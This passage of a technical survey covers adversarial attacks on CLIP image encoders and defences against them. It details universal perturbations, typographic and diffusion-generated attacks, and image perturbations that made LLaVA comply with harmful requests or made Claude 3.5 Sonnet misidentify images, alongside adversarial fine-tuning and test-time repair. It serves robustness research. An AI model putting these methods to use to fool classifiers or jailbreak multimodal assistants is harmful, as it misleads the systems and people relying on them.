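X-Transfer can also move all images towards a text the attacker chooses. *X-Transfer Attacks* tested ten texts, adding each one to the victim's class list and counting how often the victim predicted it. With the pool of 64, the success rate averaged 80.4% over the nine victims and eight datasets. It was 100% on CIFAR-10, 57.2% on ImageNet and 54.5% on cars.

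These rates are higher than one might expect, because targeted attacks are normally harder. This may be partly because the attacker's sentence, which is added as an extra option, usually has little in common with the real classes, so no other prompt competes closely with it. An attacker who wants CLIP to choose one particular car model over 195 others would probably succeed less often. A real classifier also wouldn't have the attacker's sentence on its list.

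Image search is a stricter test of how well the perturbed image matches the text. The researchers placed one perturbed image in a collection of 3,900 COCO photographs and searched for the target sentence. With the largest pool, the image ranked about 168th on average. A random photograph would rank near the middle on average, so the perturbed image did far better than chance, but many ordinary photographs still matched the sentence better.

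### Buildings, lettering and cheese

When magnified, many of the untargeted patterns from X-Transfer resemble buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, and they become clearer as the pool grows. This surprised the researchers, because untargeted perturbations for ordinary classifiers usually look meaningless to people.

They suspected that the pictures reflect the encoders' training data, and tested this with four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on captioned aerial photographs. The resulting patterns resembled aerial imagery whether the attack used ImageNet or aerial photographs, so their content comes from the encoders. It remains unclear why attacks on web-trained encoders produce pictures of buildings.

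OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labels 99.2% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 images as "ray", 76% of the traffic signs as the warning for ice, and 30.7% of the SUN397 scenes as "cheese factory". On food photographs, its three most common labels are a cheese plate, a grilled cheese sandwich and cheesecake. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had similarly found that a universal perturbation made GoogLeNet assign most images to a few dominant labels. They suggested that those labels occupy large regions of image space.

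*X-Transfer Attacks* concludes that people and CLIP see quite different things in the patterns, but I think the evidence is more mixed. A classifier whose only labels are dishes has to pick a dish, so "cheesecake" is weak evidence of what the encoder has detected. On ImageNet, the second most common answer is "dust jacket", the paper cover of a book. LLaVA, which uses the same ViT-L/14 encoder and can answer freely, described three perturbed landscapes as two book covers and an album cover. Buildings and lettering would fit on a cover. But SUN397 has labels for many kinds of building, and a cheese factory is a strange one for CLIP to pick.

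### From CLIP to other classifiers

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) use one public CLIP model to build targeted universal patterns against classifiers unrelated to CLIP. In their attack, UnivIntruder, the attacker knows the target classifier's class names but has neither its weights nor its training images. The attacker computes the pattern on a public collection of other images.

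The method works with differences between embeddings. For a public image $x$ with label $y$, it compares the movement of the image embedding with the difference between two text embeddings:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x),\ \psi(t_k)-\psi(t_y)\big)$$

The attacker treats these cosines as the scores of the victim's classes $k$ and maximises the probability of the target. Anything the public images share, such as a blue tint, should largely cancel in the first difference, so the pattern doesn't depend on it. Before computing the embeddings, UnivIntruder also slightly rotates, shifts and scales the perturbed image, flips it, and blanks out three random rectangles.

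At 32/255, the pattern made ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers choose the target class for 96.5% of images on average. On ImageNet, where the target was "hen", the average was between 67% and 70%, and it was 85.1% for the most vulnerable family of networks. Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The next table shows the success rate on ImageNet ResNet classifiers.

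| Version | Images classified as "hen" (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6 |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 66.8 |
| Target name only, no competing classes | 20.4 |
| No random transformations | 2.4 |

The random transformations make the most difference, and they also help per-image attacks transfer. The attack also fails without the competing class names, because an image can become more similar to "hen" but even more similar to "rooster".

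UnivIntruder's patterns also affected commercial systems. Xu and colleagues gave 100 images perturbed at 16/255 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from 2024. Its answers mentioned only a hen for 52 images, and both a hen and the true subject for another 28. The patterns can also serve as a starting point for query attacks. Against a ResNet-50, they cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350 for a targeted attack that uses only the model's output labels.

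Work in 2026 has extended universal attacks to captions and infrared images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines an image pattern with a fixed replacement word for captions, again without access to the model under attack. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) designs a physical patch for infrared cameras. In the paper's sample images, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 recognises people with more than 96% confidence, but with the patch it classifies them as zebras, giraffes, an elephant or a frisbee. The wrong label varies between images because the patch only has to move embeddings away from "person" and doesn't have to resemble any particular object.

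### Twelve brightness steps instead of one

A budget of 12/255 is twelve times the budget at which tailored white-box attacks remove nearly all of CLIP's accuracy. Not all of that difference is due to using one pattern for every image, because X-Transfer was also tested on models the attacker didn't have. On food photographs, the tailored two-surrogate attack by Inkawhich and colleagues reduced accuracy by about 98% in relative terms at 16/255, compared with 80% for X-Transfer's best universal pattern at 12/255. The victim models and budgets differ, but using a single pattern seems to weaken the attack moderately at budgets of this size.

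It is probably much greater at small budgets. Fang and colleagues found that raising C-PGC's budget from 12/255 to 16/255 helped only a little, but at 4/255 the attack was "severely compromised". They explain that such a faint pattern can't carry enough information to work on varied images. UnivIntruder's success rate on CIFAR-10 also fell sharply, from 92.9% at 24/255 to 71.1% at 16/255.

The linear estimate is consistent with this. At 1/255, a universal pattern would work only if nearly the whole gradient were the same for every image, unless typical gradients are much larger than the minimum needed to close the margin. Optimising a white-box pattern for a single CLIP model at 1/255 or 2/255 would test this directly, because it would separate the loss in effectiveness from using one pattern for all images from the loss due to transfer between models.

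The larger budget also makes the change easier to see. Xu and colleagues showed perturbed images to ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness. At 16/255, the volunteers judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of the samples, and at 32/255 they could see it in most.

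## How is CLIP fooled when changes need not be small?

When there is no limit on how much the pixels can change, the easiest way to fool CLIP is to write a wrong class name on the picture. An attacker can also surround the true object with misleading ones, or adjust random noise until CLIP confidently assigns it to a class. Many of these images also fool models the attacker never had access to, whereas changes of one or two brightness steps seldom do. However, CLIP's answer is harder to prove wrong, because the picture may no longer show the true class.

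### What replaces the pixel budget

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, a method for generating misleading images, start from an imaginary perfect human labeller $O$. An image $x$ is an unconstrained adversarial example for a classifier $f$ if

$$f(x)\neq O(x)$$

A constrained example must also lie within $\varepsilon$ of a natural photograph. Because of this limit, researchers don't have to ask anyone for $O(x)$. If no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, people will see the same thing as before, so the original label still holds.

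The budget is far too strict as a measure of what people see. Brightening a photograph of a dog by 20/255 is five times the change that a budget of 4/255 allows, and shifting the dog sideways by a few pixels can exceed the budget by much more, but people still see a dog in both cases.

The most direct replacement is to ask people what the image shows, but this is slow, and people may disagree about similar classes such as dog breeds. A perceptual distance compares two images by their features in a neural network instead of their pixels, so shifting an image slightly counts as a small change. But it needs an original to compare with, which a newly generated image doesn't have, and an attacker may be able to fool the network that measures it. Realism scores such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) need no original. FID compares the statistics of network features in a set of generated images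 with those in a set of real ones. A lower FID means the sets are more alike, but FID doesn't test whether each image shows the right object.

### A word on the picture

In their 2024 benchmark, Wang and colleagues picked a random wrong class for each test image and wrote its name on the image, in eight places for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10. They call the resulting datasets ImageNet-T and CIFAR-10-T (T for "typographic"). The table shows the percentage of images for which each model predicted the written class and the true class.

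| Model | CIFAR-10-T, written | CIFAR-10-T, true | ImageNet-T, written | ImageNet-T, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 99.40 | 0.22 | 40.42 | 22.61 |
| CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 97.85 | 2.07 | 50.22 | 27.99 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 77.47 | 17.08 | 13.07 | 45.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 89.84 | 9.51 | 25.07 | 45.59 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 8.16 | 13.90 | 0.03 | 68.66 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 3.73 | 65.12 | 0.02 | 75.03 |

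The attacker needs only a class name, not weights, gradients or queries. The supervised models almost never predict the written class on ImageNet-T because they learned from pictures with numbered labels, which don't connect a word with the thing it names. CLIP learned from captions, which often repeat text that appears in the image, so a written word moves the image embedding towards the matching prompt. Scale doesn't help here, as the larger ResNet-50x16 predicts the written class on ImageNet-T more often than ResNet-50 does.

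The CIFAR-10-T figures probably overstate the effect of reading. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so four copies of a word can hide much of the picture. The supervised ResNet-50 scores 13.9% there, barely above chance, even though it rarely predicts the written class. On ImageNet-T, which is a fairer test, CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores about 18 points below its ordinary ImageNet accuracy, compared with a drop of less than 4 points for the supervised ViT-B/32.

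It is debatable whether a written word makes an image an adversarial example. The true object and the word are both visible, and a caption might well mention the word. Fort argues that a sticker with a class name on it shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial attack.

In Fort's March 2021 experiments, a pixel perturbation overrode the word on a sticker. Fort also pasted a handwritten sticker with the correct class name on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. The stickers did not make CLIP more robust, and small pixel changes could still make it assign these images to another class.

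Fort then varied which pixels the attack could change. In one example, a sticker reading "DEER" made CLIP label a bird as a deer, and the attack tried to change the label to "automobile". CLIP gave automobile a probability of 98% when the attack could change every pixel, and 96% when it could change only those outside the sticker. When the attack could change only the sticker, it often failed with the same budget, perhaps because the sticker covers a small area. Fort also cut out an attacked sticker and pasted it on new photographs. CLIP then gave the photographs their true class, so the perturbation depended on the original picture around the sticker and also made the word less effective. These are individual examples, and Fort gives no success rates for them.

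### Images grown from noise

Inkawhich and colleagues avoided the problem of preserving the true class by starting from random noise, which has none. For a noise image $x$, they looked for an image $z$ that maximises

$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_c)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(x)\big)$$

where $t_c$ is a text for the chosen class and $\lambda$ is 0.25. They computed the images on two LAION models, and most of them also got the chosen label from OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

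A zero-shot classifier has to pick one of its prompts, so it can't be right about noise. Testing whether it could have rejected the images is more informative. Inkawhich and colleagues used a detector that turns the similarities into probabilities and rejects an image if the highest one is too low. Its threshold accepts 95% of real photographs. On ViT-H/14, one of the two models used to make the images, every noise image passed, and nearly all scored higher than real photographs. On OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 69.4% passed with the pet breeds and 82.6% with the ImageNet classes.

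The finished images contain some visible structure, but Inkawhich and colleagues argue that they are clearly not natural photographs. They could therefore fool an automatic filter, but they are unlikely to fool a person who checks its decisions.

### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and decodes it into pixels at the end.

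One approach is to convert a photograph into a latent and optimise that latent by gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss on the decoded picture. The decoder tends to produce plausible images, so the changes can show up as altered shapes and materials instead of noise. Collins and colleagues compare two such attacks. DiffAttack keeps the decoded picture close to the original, while ACA, a content-based attack from 2023, can alter what the picture contains.

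The alternative is to guide the generation of a new picture. Suppose NatADiff has to draw a tiger that a classifier labels "toilet paper". At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, once without a prompt, as $\epsilon(x_t)$, and once with a prompt $p$, as $\epsilon(x_t,p)$. The difference $v_p=\epsilon(x_t,p)-\epsilon(x_t)$ is the direction in which the prompt steers the picture. NatADiff replaces the prediction with

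$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{tiger}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{toilet paper and tiger}}-s\,\beta\,g$$

Here $g$ is the unit-length gradient of the classifier's log-probability for "toilet paper", $\beta$ depends on the noise level, and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. With the usual settings of $\omega=\rho=7.5$ and $\mu=0.2$, the tiger prompt has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt has a weight of 1.5.

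To compute $g$, NatADiff estimates the finished picture from the current step, transforms this estimate in several ways and averages the classifier's scores. This weakens fine perturbations that work only on one exact image, and encourages visible features of the wrong class. During part of the process, NatADiff also adds noise back and repeats steps, which can repair an implausible picture. If the classifier still isn't fooled, the method restarts with a larger $s$, for up to five attempts in all. Each picture takes about 103 seconds on a consumer graphics card, whereas ten steps of PGD on CLIP take a fraction of a second.

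An attacker could use the same procedure on zero-shot CLIP by replacing the classifier's scores with cosine similarities. Collins and colleagues tested it on supervised ImageNet classifiers and used CLIP only to choose a wrong class whose name resembles the true one. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified by the ResNet-50 used to make them, and the average percentage misclassified by eight other classifiers. It therefore shows how the methods compare, but not how often they would fool CLIP.

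| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | nothing | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| PGD | pixels, within a budget | 99.4 | 7.3 |
| NCF | colours | 74.8 | 30.0 |
| DiffAttack | latent, kept close to the original | 92.5 | 41.6 |
| ACA | latent, with freer changes of content | 78.8 | 49.6 |
| Classifier gradient only | generates a new picture | 99.9 | 38.9 |
| NatADiff | generates a new picture | 99.3 | 64.3 |

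NatADiff transfers far better than plain PGD, but the 64.3% probably includes many ordinary errors. The 5.7% error without an attack is for real photographs, so it isn't a baseline for pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. Collins and colleagues explain that the version using only the classifier's gradient changes a generated picture only slightly, in effect adding a small perturbation. Such perturbations hardly transfer in the PGD row, yet the other classifiers misclassify 38.9% of this version's pictures. So perhaps a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures would count as misclassified without any attack, which would account for about half of NatADiff's rate.

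Some of the pictures may not show the class in the prompt. Collins and colleagues varied $\mu$, which controls how strongly the joint prompt pulls the picture towards both classes. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate over all nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5% and improved the FID relative to ordinary ImageNet photographs from 67.7 to 61.7. But when they looked at the pictures made with large values, they found that some contained both objects and others contained only the wrong one, so some of the answers counted as errors were correct. They settled on 0.2 for that reason.

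This also complicates the comparison of transfer rates. If an altered picture of a tiger no longer shows a tiger, every good classifier will label it as something else, and the attack will be counted as a success. Invalid pictures therefore transfer better than valid ones. The reverse problem arises when a picture is too poor to recognise. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible defects inflated the success rate of targeted attacks on ViT-H, the largest classifier in the study.

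### Colour, lighting and viewpoint

Some attacks keep the object and change only how it appears. They can be written as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)$$

where $T_\theta$ recolours the image, moves a lamp or moves the camera, and $\theta$ holds the settings. There may be only a handful of settings, compared with 150,528 pixel values, so the attacker has much less freedom. On the other hand, someone could carry out many of these changes in front of a real camera.

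NCF (Natural Color Fool), which changes only colours, fooled the ResNet-50 on about three quarters of images and the other classifiers on 30%. Recolouring leaves shapes intact, so it usually doesn't change the true class, although turning a lemon green can. Changing the viewpoint is harder because one photograph doesn't show the back of an object, so the attacker needs a three-dimensional model or more photographs.

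CLIP loses accuracy when viewpoints and backgrounds vary, even if nobody chooses them to fool it. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on ObjectNet, which varies both. Accuracy fell from 64.1% on ImageNet to 43.7% on ObjectNet for ViT-B/32, and from 74.6% to 66.9% for ViT-L/14. These figures don't separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the background. An attacker who could search the same viewpoints and backgrounds for the worst combination would lower accuracy further.

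### Misleading surroundings

ImageNet-D is a test set of generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", then used Stable Diffusion to generate the pictures. CLIP's ViT-L/14 labelled between 93.8% and 95.8% of them correctly, a much higher rate than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so unusual combinations evidently don't often make it misclassify pictures.

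For the test set, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that three CLIP models, including ViT-L/14, and a supervised ResNet-50 all misclassified. After people had checked them, 4,835 remained. Three CLIP models not used in the selection classified only about 22% of these correctly. Many of the wrong labels fit the setting. For example, ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks.

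Human labelling is the main strength of ImageNet-D. Graduate students checked the pictures first. Paid workers then answered two questions about a sample of them: whether they could recognise the labelled object, and whether the object shown could be used as one. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed control questions, and report 91.09% agreement. The second question is lenient, though, since an object can be used as a ladle and still look more like a bowl.

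Chat models did better than CLIP, but they only had to choose between the true class and the wrong class that ViT-L/14 ranked highest, so guessing would score 50%. MiniGPT-4 reached 72.0% and the original LLaVA 49.7%. LLaVA contains CLIP's encoder, so its result is not independent of CLIP's.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, chose misleading surroundings by looking inside the model. A neuron is a single unit in one of the encoder's hidden layers. They added up how each neuron in ViT-B/32 affects the image embedding through the later attention layers, and found that it pushes the embedding roughly along one fixed direction $r_n$. They approximated this direction by a weighted sum of word embeddings:

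$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_{n,j}\,\psi(\text{word}_j)$$

Many neurons are each associated with unrelated things. The words for one neuron include both "yacht" and "cabriolet", so a boat in a picture might push the picture's embedding towards cars.

To make a picture of class $y$ that CLIP takes for class $c$, Gandelsman and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They compute $v=\psi(t_c)-\psi(t_y)$, the direction from the true class to the wrong one, and select the 100 neurons whose directions align most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively.
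2. They give each of 30,000 common words the score $\sum_n\gamma_{n,j}\,(v\cdot r_n)$ over those neurons and keep the top 25, after filtering out synonyms of the wrong class.
3. A language model writes short picture descriptions that name the true class and use as many of these words as possible, without naming the wrong class.
4. An image generator draws ten pictures for each of ten descriptions.
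5. The researchers remove any picture that contains the wrong class or lacks the true one.

The next table shows how many pictures out of 100 fooled ViT-B/32 when it had only the two classes to choose from, averaged over three runs.

| True class and wrong class | Selected neurons | Words closest to $v$ | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| dog, deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
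| bird, frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| ship, truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ship, automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The success rates are low, and for bird and frog the first two methods differ by no more than the variation between runs. But the random-neuron column provides a baseline, which the NatADiff comparison lacks. Pictures cluttered with arbitrary objects fool CLIP about 1% of the time or less, so most of the successes are due to the information from the neurons. The attack needs the model's weights to analyse the neurons, but it doesn't need gradients for the pictures.

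### Attacks or ordinary errors?

The table sets these methods beside a small-budget attack.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Success on CLIP | Success on other models | Protection of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | weights | nearly 100% | weak without special techniques | pixel budget |
| Written class name | the name | 13–50% on ImageNet-T, 77–99% on CIFAR-10-T | almost none on supervised ImageNet models | object stays in view |
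| Image from noise | two public CLIP models | 100% white-box | 77.8–94.0% on another CLIP model | no true class |
| Selected neurons | weights, a language model and an image generator | 5–23%, two classes | not measured | researchers remove invalid pictures |
| ImageNet-D | four models and an image generator | about 5% of pictures before selection | about 78% on other CLIP models | human labelling |
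| NatADiff | gradients of one classifier and a diffusion model | not measured | 64.3% on supervised models | cautious choice of $\mu$ |

The definitions that Collins and colleagues use don't separate attacks from ordinary errors, because a misclassified photograph counts as an adversarial example with a perturbation of zero. A more useful test is whether the attacker's method produces more errors than the same source of images would without it. The neuron-guided pictures pass this test, but the evidence suggests that the ImageNet-D errors are ordinary ones that different models share.

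Zhang and colleagues provide that evidence by applying the same selection to real ImageNet photographs, keeping those that the chosen models all misclassified. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 11.1% on these photographs, compared with 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Selection can therefore make a test set this hard without generated pictures or strange backgrounds. Some of the photographs may have had wrong labels, which the human check would have removed from ImageNet-D, so the difference in difficulty may be smaller than these scores suggest.

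An attacker can still use CLIP's ordinary errors. If CLIP misclassifies 5% of generated pictures, an attacker who can see its answers needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that fools it. An attacker without access to the target model can instead select pictures that fool public models, as Zhang and colleagues did, though pictures that fool four models at once are rarer.

Shared errors would also explain why such pictures transfer so well between models. Any model trained on photographs may associate a badminton court with rackets, whereas a tiny pixel perturbation exploits details of one encoder. Defences against small changes may not remove such associations. An adversarially trained ResNet misclassified 65.3% of NatADiff pictures made with a ResNet-50, not much less than the 72.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

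## Can the weakness be trained away or repaired at test time?

Training can remove part of the weakness. After a few hours of fine-tuning on attacked images, a CLIP model can correctly classify about 40% of images under perturbations of size 1/255, compared with almost none for the original model. Fine-tuning usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, and the model is much less robust at 4/255. Other defences leave the encoder unchanged and repair each image or its embedding at test time. Papers on some of these defences report higher accuracy under attack, but most of the gain disappears when the attacker knows about the repair.

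### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial fine-tuning repeats two steps. It attacks a batch of training images with PGD, then updates the image encoder to lower the loss on the attacked images. TeCoA, which *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced in 2022, aligns each attacked image with the text for its class. For an image $x$ of class $y$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}$$

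where the $t_k$ are the prompts for the training classes, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. FARE, the 2024 method from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, which stays frozen. The attacker pushes the embedding away from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, as in the label-free attack, and training pulls it back. The loss is small only if the new encoder resists the attack and still gives clean images roughly their original embeddings.

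TeCoA's loss has no such anchor. It depends only on the cosines between an image's embedding and those of the training prompts, so training can move image embeddings in any way that keeps the correct prompt's cosine highest. For example, ImageNet has very few flower classes, so the encoder could stop distinguishing two kinds of lily without raising the loss.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of ViT-L/14 after two epochs of training on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. The attacks are the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack.

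| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

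TeCoA trained at 2/255 improves clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but loses 13 points on the other datasets, about twice as much as FARE. On flowers, clean accuracy falls from 79.2% to 51.8% with TeCoA and to 70.6% with FARE. On satellite images, though, both methods lower it from 62.6% to about 26%. FARE's loss preserves embeddings only for the images it trains on, which are ImageNet photographs that look little like satellite images.

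Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping an image's embedding in place also preserves its similarity to every text $t$:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

For the dog photograph with a margin of 0.04, the theorem guarantees that the label stays the same only if the embedding moves by less than 1% of its length. Fine-tuning moves embeddings much further. Cui and colleagues scaled the embeddings of clean images to length 1 and compared them before and after fine-tuning ViT-B/32. The mean squared distance was 0.161 for FARE and 0.444 for TeCoA, or distances of roughly 0.4 and 0.67. The theorem therefore can't explain why FARE keeps most of its clean accuracy. Presumably, much of the movement is in directions that affect competing classes about equally.

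### Accuracy in 2026

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on a million image-caption pairs from the web instead of ImageNet. It perturbs all 256 images in a batch together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed images with their captions. The full version also penalises changes in the embeddings and match probabilities.

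For ViT-B/32, AdvFLYP reaches 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets, with 55.8% clean accuracy. The original model has 62.0% clean accuracy but near-zero accuracy under attack.

The captions seem to matter more than the web images. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, training with a contrastive loss on ImageNet images and class prompts gave 33.3% robust accuracy. Using machine-written captions for the ImageNet images and adding the penalty on embeddings raised this to 36.9%. Replacing these image-caption pairs with web data added only another 0.8 points. Captions describe more than class names do, so they probably constrain the encoder in more directions.

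Cui and colleagues' TRAG adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the attacked embedding and the original clean one, both scaled to length 1, the penalty is $\Delta^{\top}M_x\Delta$. Replacing $M_x$ with the identity matrix would penalise movement equally in all directions, much as FARE does. To construct $M_x$, they calculate how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name changes when its input word vectors change slightly. Movement in the directions of the largest changes gets a higher penalty, and the class names most similar to the image have the most influence on $M_x$.

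The table gives average accuracy (%) for ViT-B/32. A dash means the study's main results have no figure for that combination of training and test budgets.

| Method | Training budget | Datasets | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 14 | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| AdvFLYP | 1/255 | 14 | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |
| TRAG | 1/255 | 16 | 63.7 | 44.4 | – | – |
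| TRAG | 2/255 | 16 | 59.6 | – | 35.1 | – |
| TRAG | 4/255 | 16 | 54.6 | – | – | 22.2 |

The two studies' results aren't directly comparable. PMG-AFT, an earlier fine-tuning method, scores 33.9% at 1/255 in one study and 42.7% in the other, a larger gap than the one between AdvFLYP and TRAG. The TRAG average includes ImageNet, which the model was trained on, and its evaluation attacks the model with two parts of AutoAttack, using 20 steps each. In a direct comparison at 2/255, with ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on the same captioned images, TRAG scored 35.1% and AdvFLYP 29.0%. TRAG therefore seems better, although AdvFLYP wasn't using its own training data in that comparison.

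Most of TRAG's improvement over TeCoA seems to come from keeping embeddings near their original positions, rather than from its elaborate weighting. At 2/255, TeCoA has 49.2% clean and 26.3% robust accuracy in the same study. Adding an equal penalty in all directions raises these to 58.7% and 34.4%, and TRAG's weighting raises them further to 59.6% and 35.1%.

Testing with a weak attack can still make a failed defence look partly effective. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the defence TGA-ZSR, trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, kept 9.3% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 but only 0.02% under AutoAttack. In the TRAG study, a version trained at 2/255 kept 29.3% when tested at the same budget, so the mismatch between training and test budgets may explain the failure.

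### Why clean accuracy falls

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* measured how far slight random noise moves the embedding of a clean image, and found that adversarial fine-tuning reduced this movement by orders of magnitude. The researchers argue that the encoder becomes robust by becoming less sensitive to pixel changes, which also makes it worse at representing fine detail. It may, for example, confuse two similar aircraft that differ only in small details.

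The choice of training classes also matters. When the same researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with TeCoA on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, clean accuracy on those classes rose from 57.6% to 70.9%, but the average over 16 other datasets fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. With FARE, the average fell only to 51.0%, but robust accuracy at 1/255 was 20.0%, compared with 26.5% for TeCoA.

Training with larger perturbations makes the trade-off worse. Raising TRAG's training budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 9 points, and the resulting model still misclassifies more than three quarters of images attacked at 4/255. CLIP models can be more robust than this, since ΔCLIP, which was trained on attacked web images from the start, averages 54.6% accuracy at the same budget.

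### Other kinds of change

All these figures are for L-infinity attacks, and they guarantee little about other changes. A model that resists every L-infinity change up to 4/255 is only certain to resist L2 changes up to the same length, about 0.016, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value. That range is tiny, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1. Some robustness may carry over to larger L2 changes. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, which was not a zero-shot CLIP model, kept 47.0% accuracy on ImageNet against L2 changes of length up to 2.

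A patch can change a pixel value by up to 255 steps, far more than the four steps that these methods train against. Neither loss trains the encoder to ignore patches or written words. FARE may even preserve the encoder's response to written words, because it trains the encoder to reproduce the original embeddings of clean images. Adversarial training also gave a ResNet little protection against the unrestricted images that NatADiff generates, and TeCoA sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy on the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A.

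Tests with LLaVA suggest that some protection extends to pixel budgets larger than the one used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 requests before the attack and 36 under an attack with a budget of 64/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it complied with 13 and 23. The researchers caution that a better attack might succeed more often.

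Forcing an exact output is also much harder after fine-tuning. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attacks that always worked on the original LLaVA never succeeded with a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at that budget, even with 10,000 steps. The same FARE encoder keeps only 32.4% zero-shot accuracy at 4/255, so an attacker can still cause mistakes, even if they can't force an exact sentence.

### Repair without training

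*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* starts from the observation that attacked images are unusually stable. For random noise $n$, it measures the relative movement of the embedding:

$$r=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, $r$ is smaller for attacked images than for clean ones. With much stronger noise, it rises disproportionately. The paper argues that this happens because PGD finds the direction the encoder responds to most, while random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, whether the image is attacked or clean. It seems more likely that PGD ends near a peak of the loss, where small changes have little effect.

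The defence uses this stability to decide whether to attack the image again:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures $r$. If $r$ is at least 0.2, it classifies the noisy image.
2. Otherwise, it takes a few PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its current position, again within 4/255.
3. It averages the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classifies the result.

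Step 2 is a label-free attack used as a defence. It uses no information about where the correct embedding lies, only evidence that the current one is suspicious. Against ten-step PGD from an attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence, average accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 2.7% to 39.2% at 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8% in the first test and to 56.0% in the second, where the drop was larger because the defence used more counterattack steps. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% and 34.0% in the same two tests.

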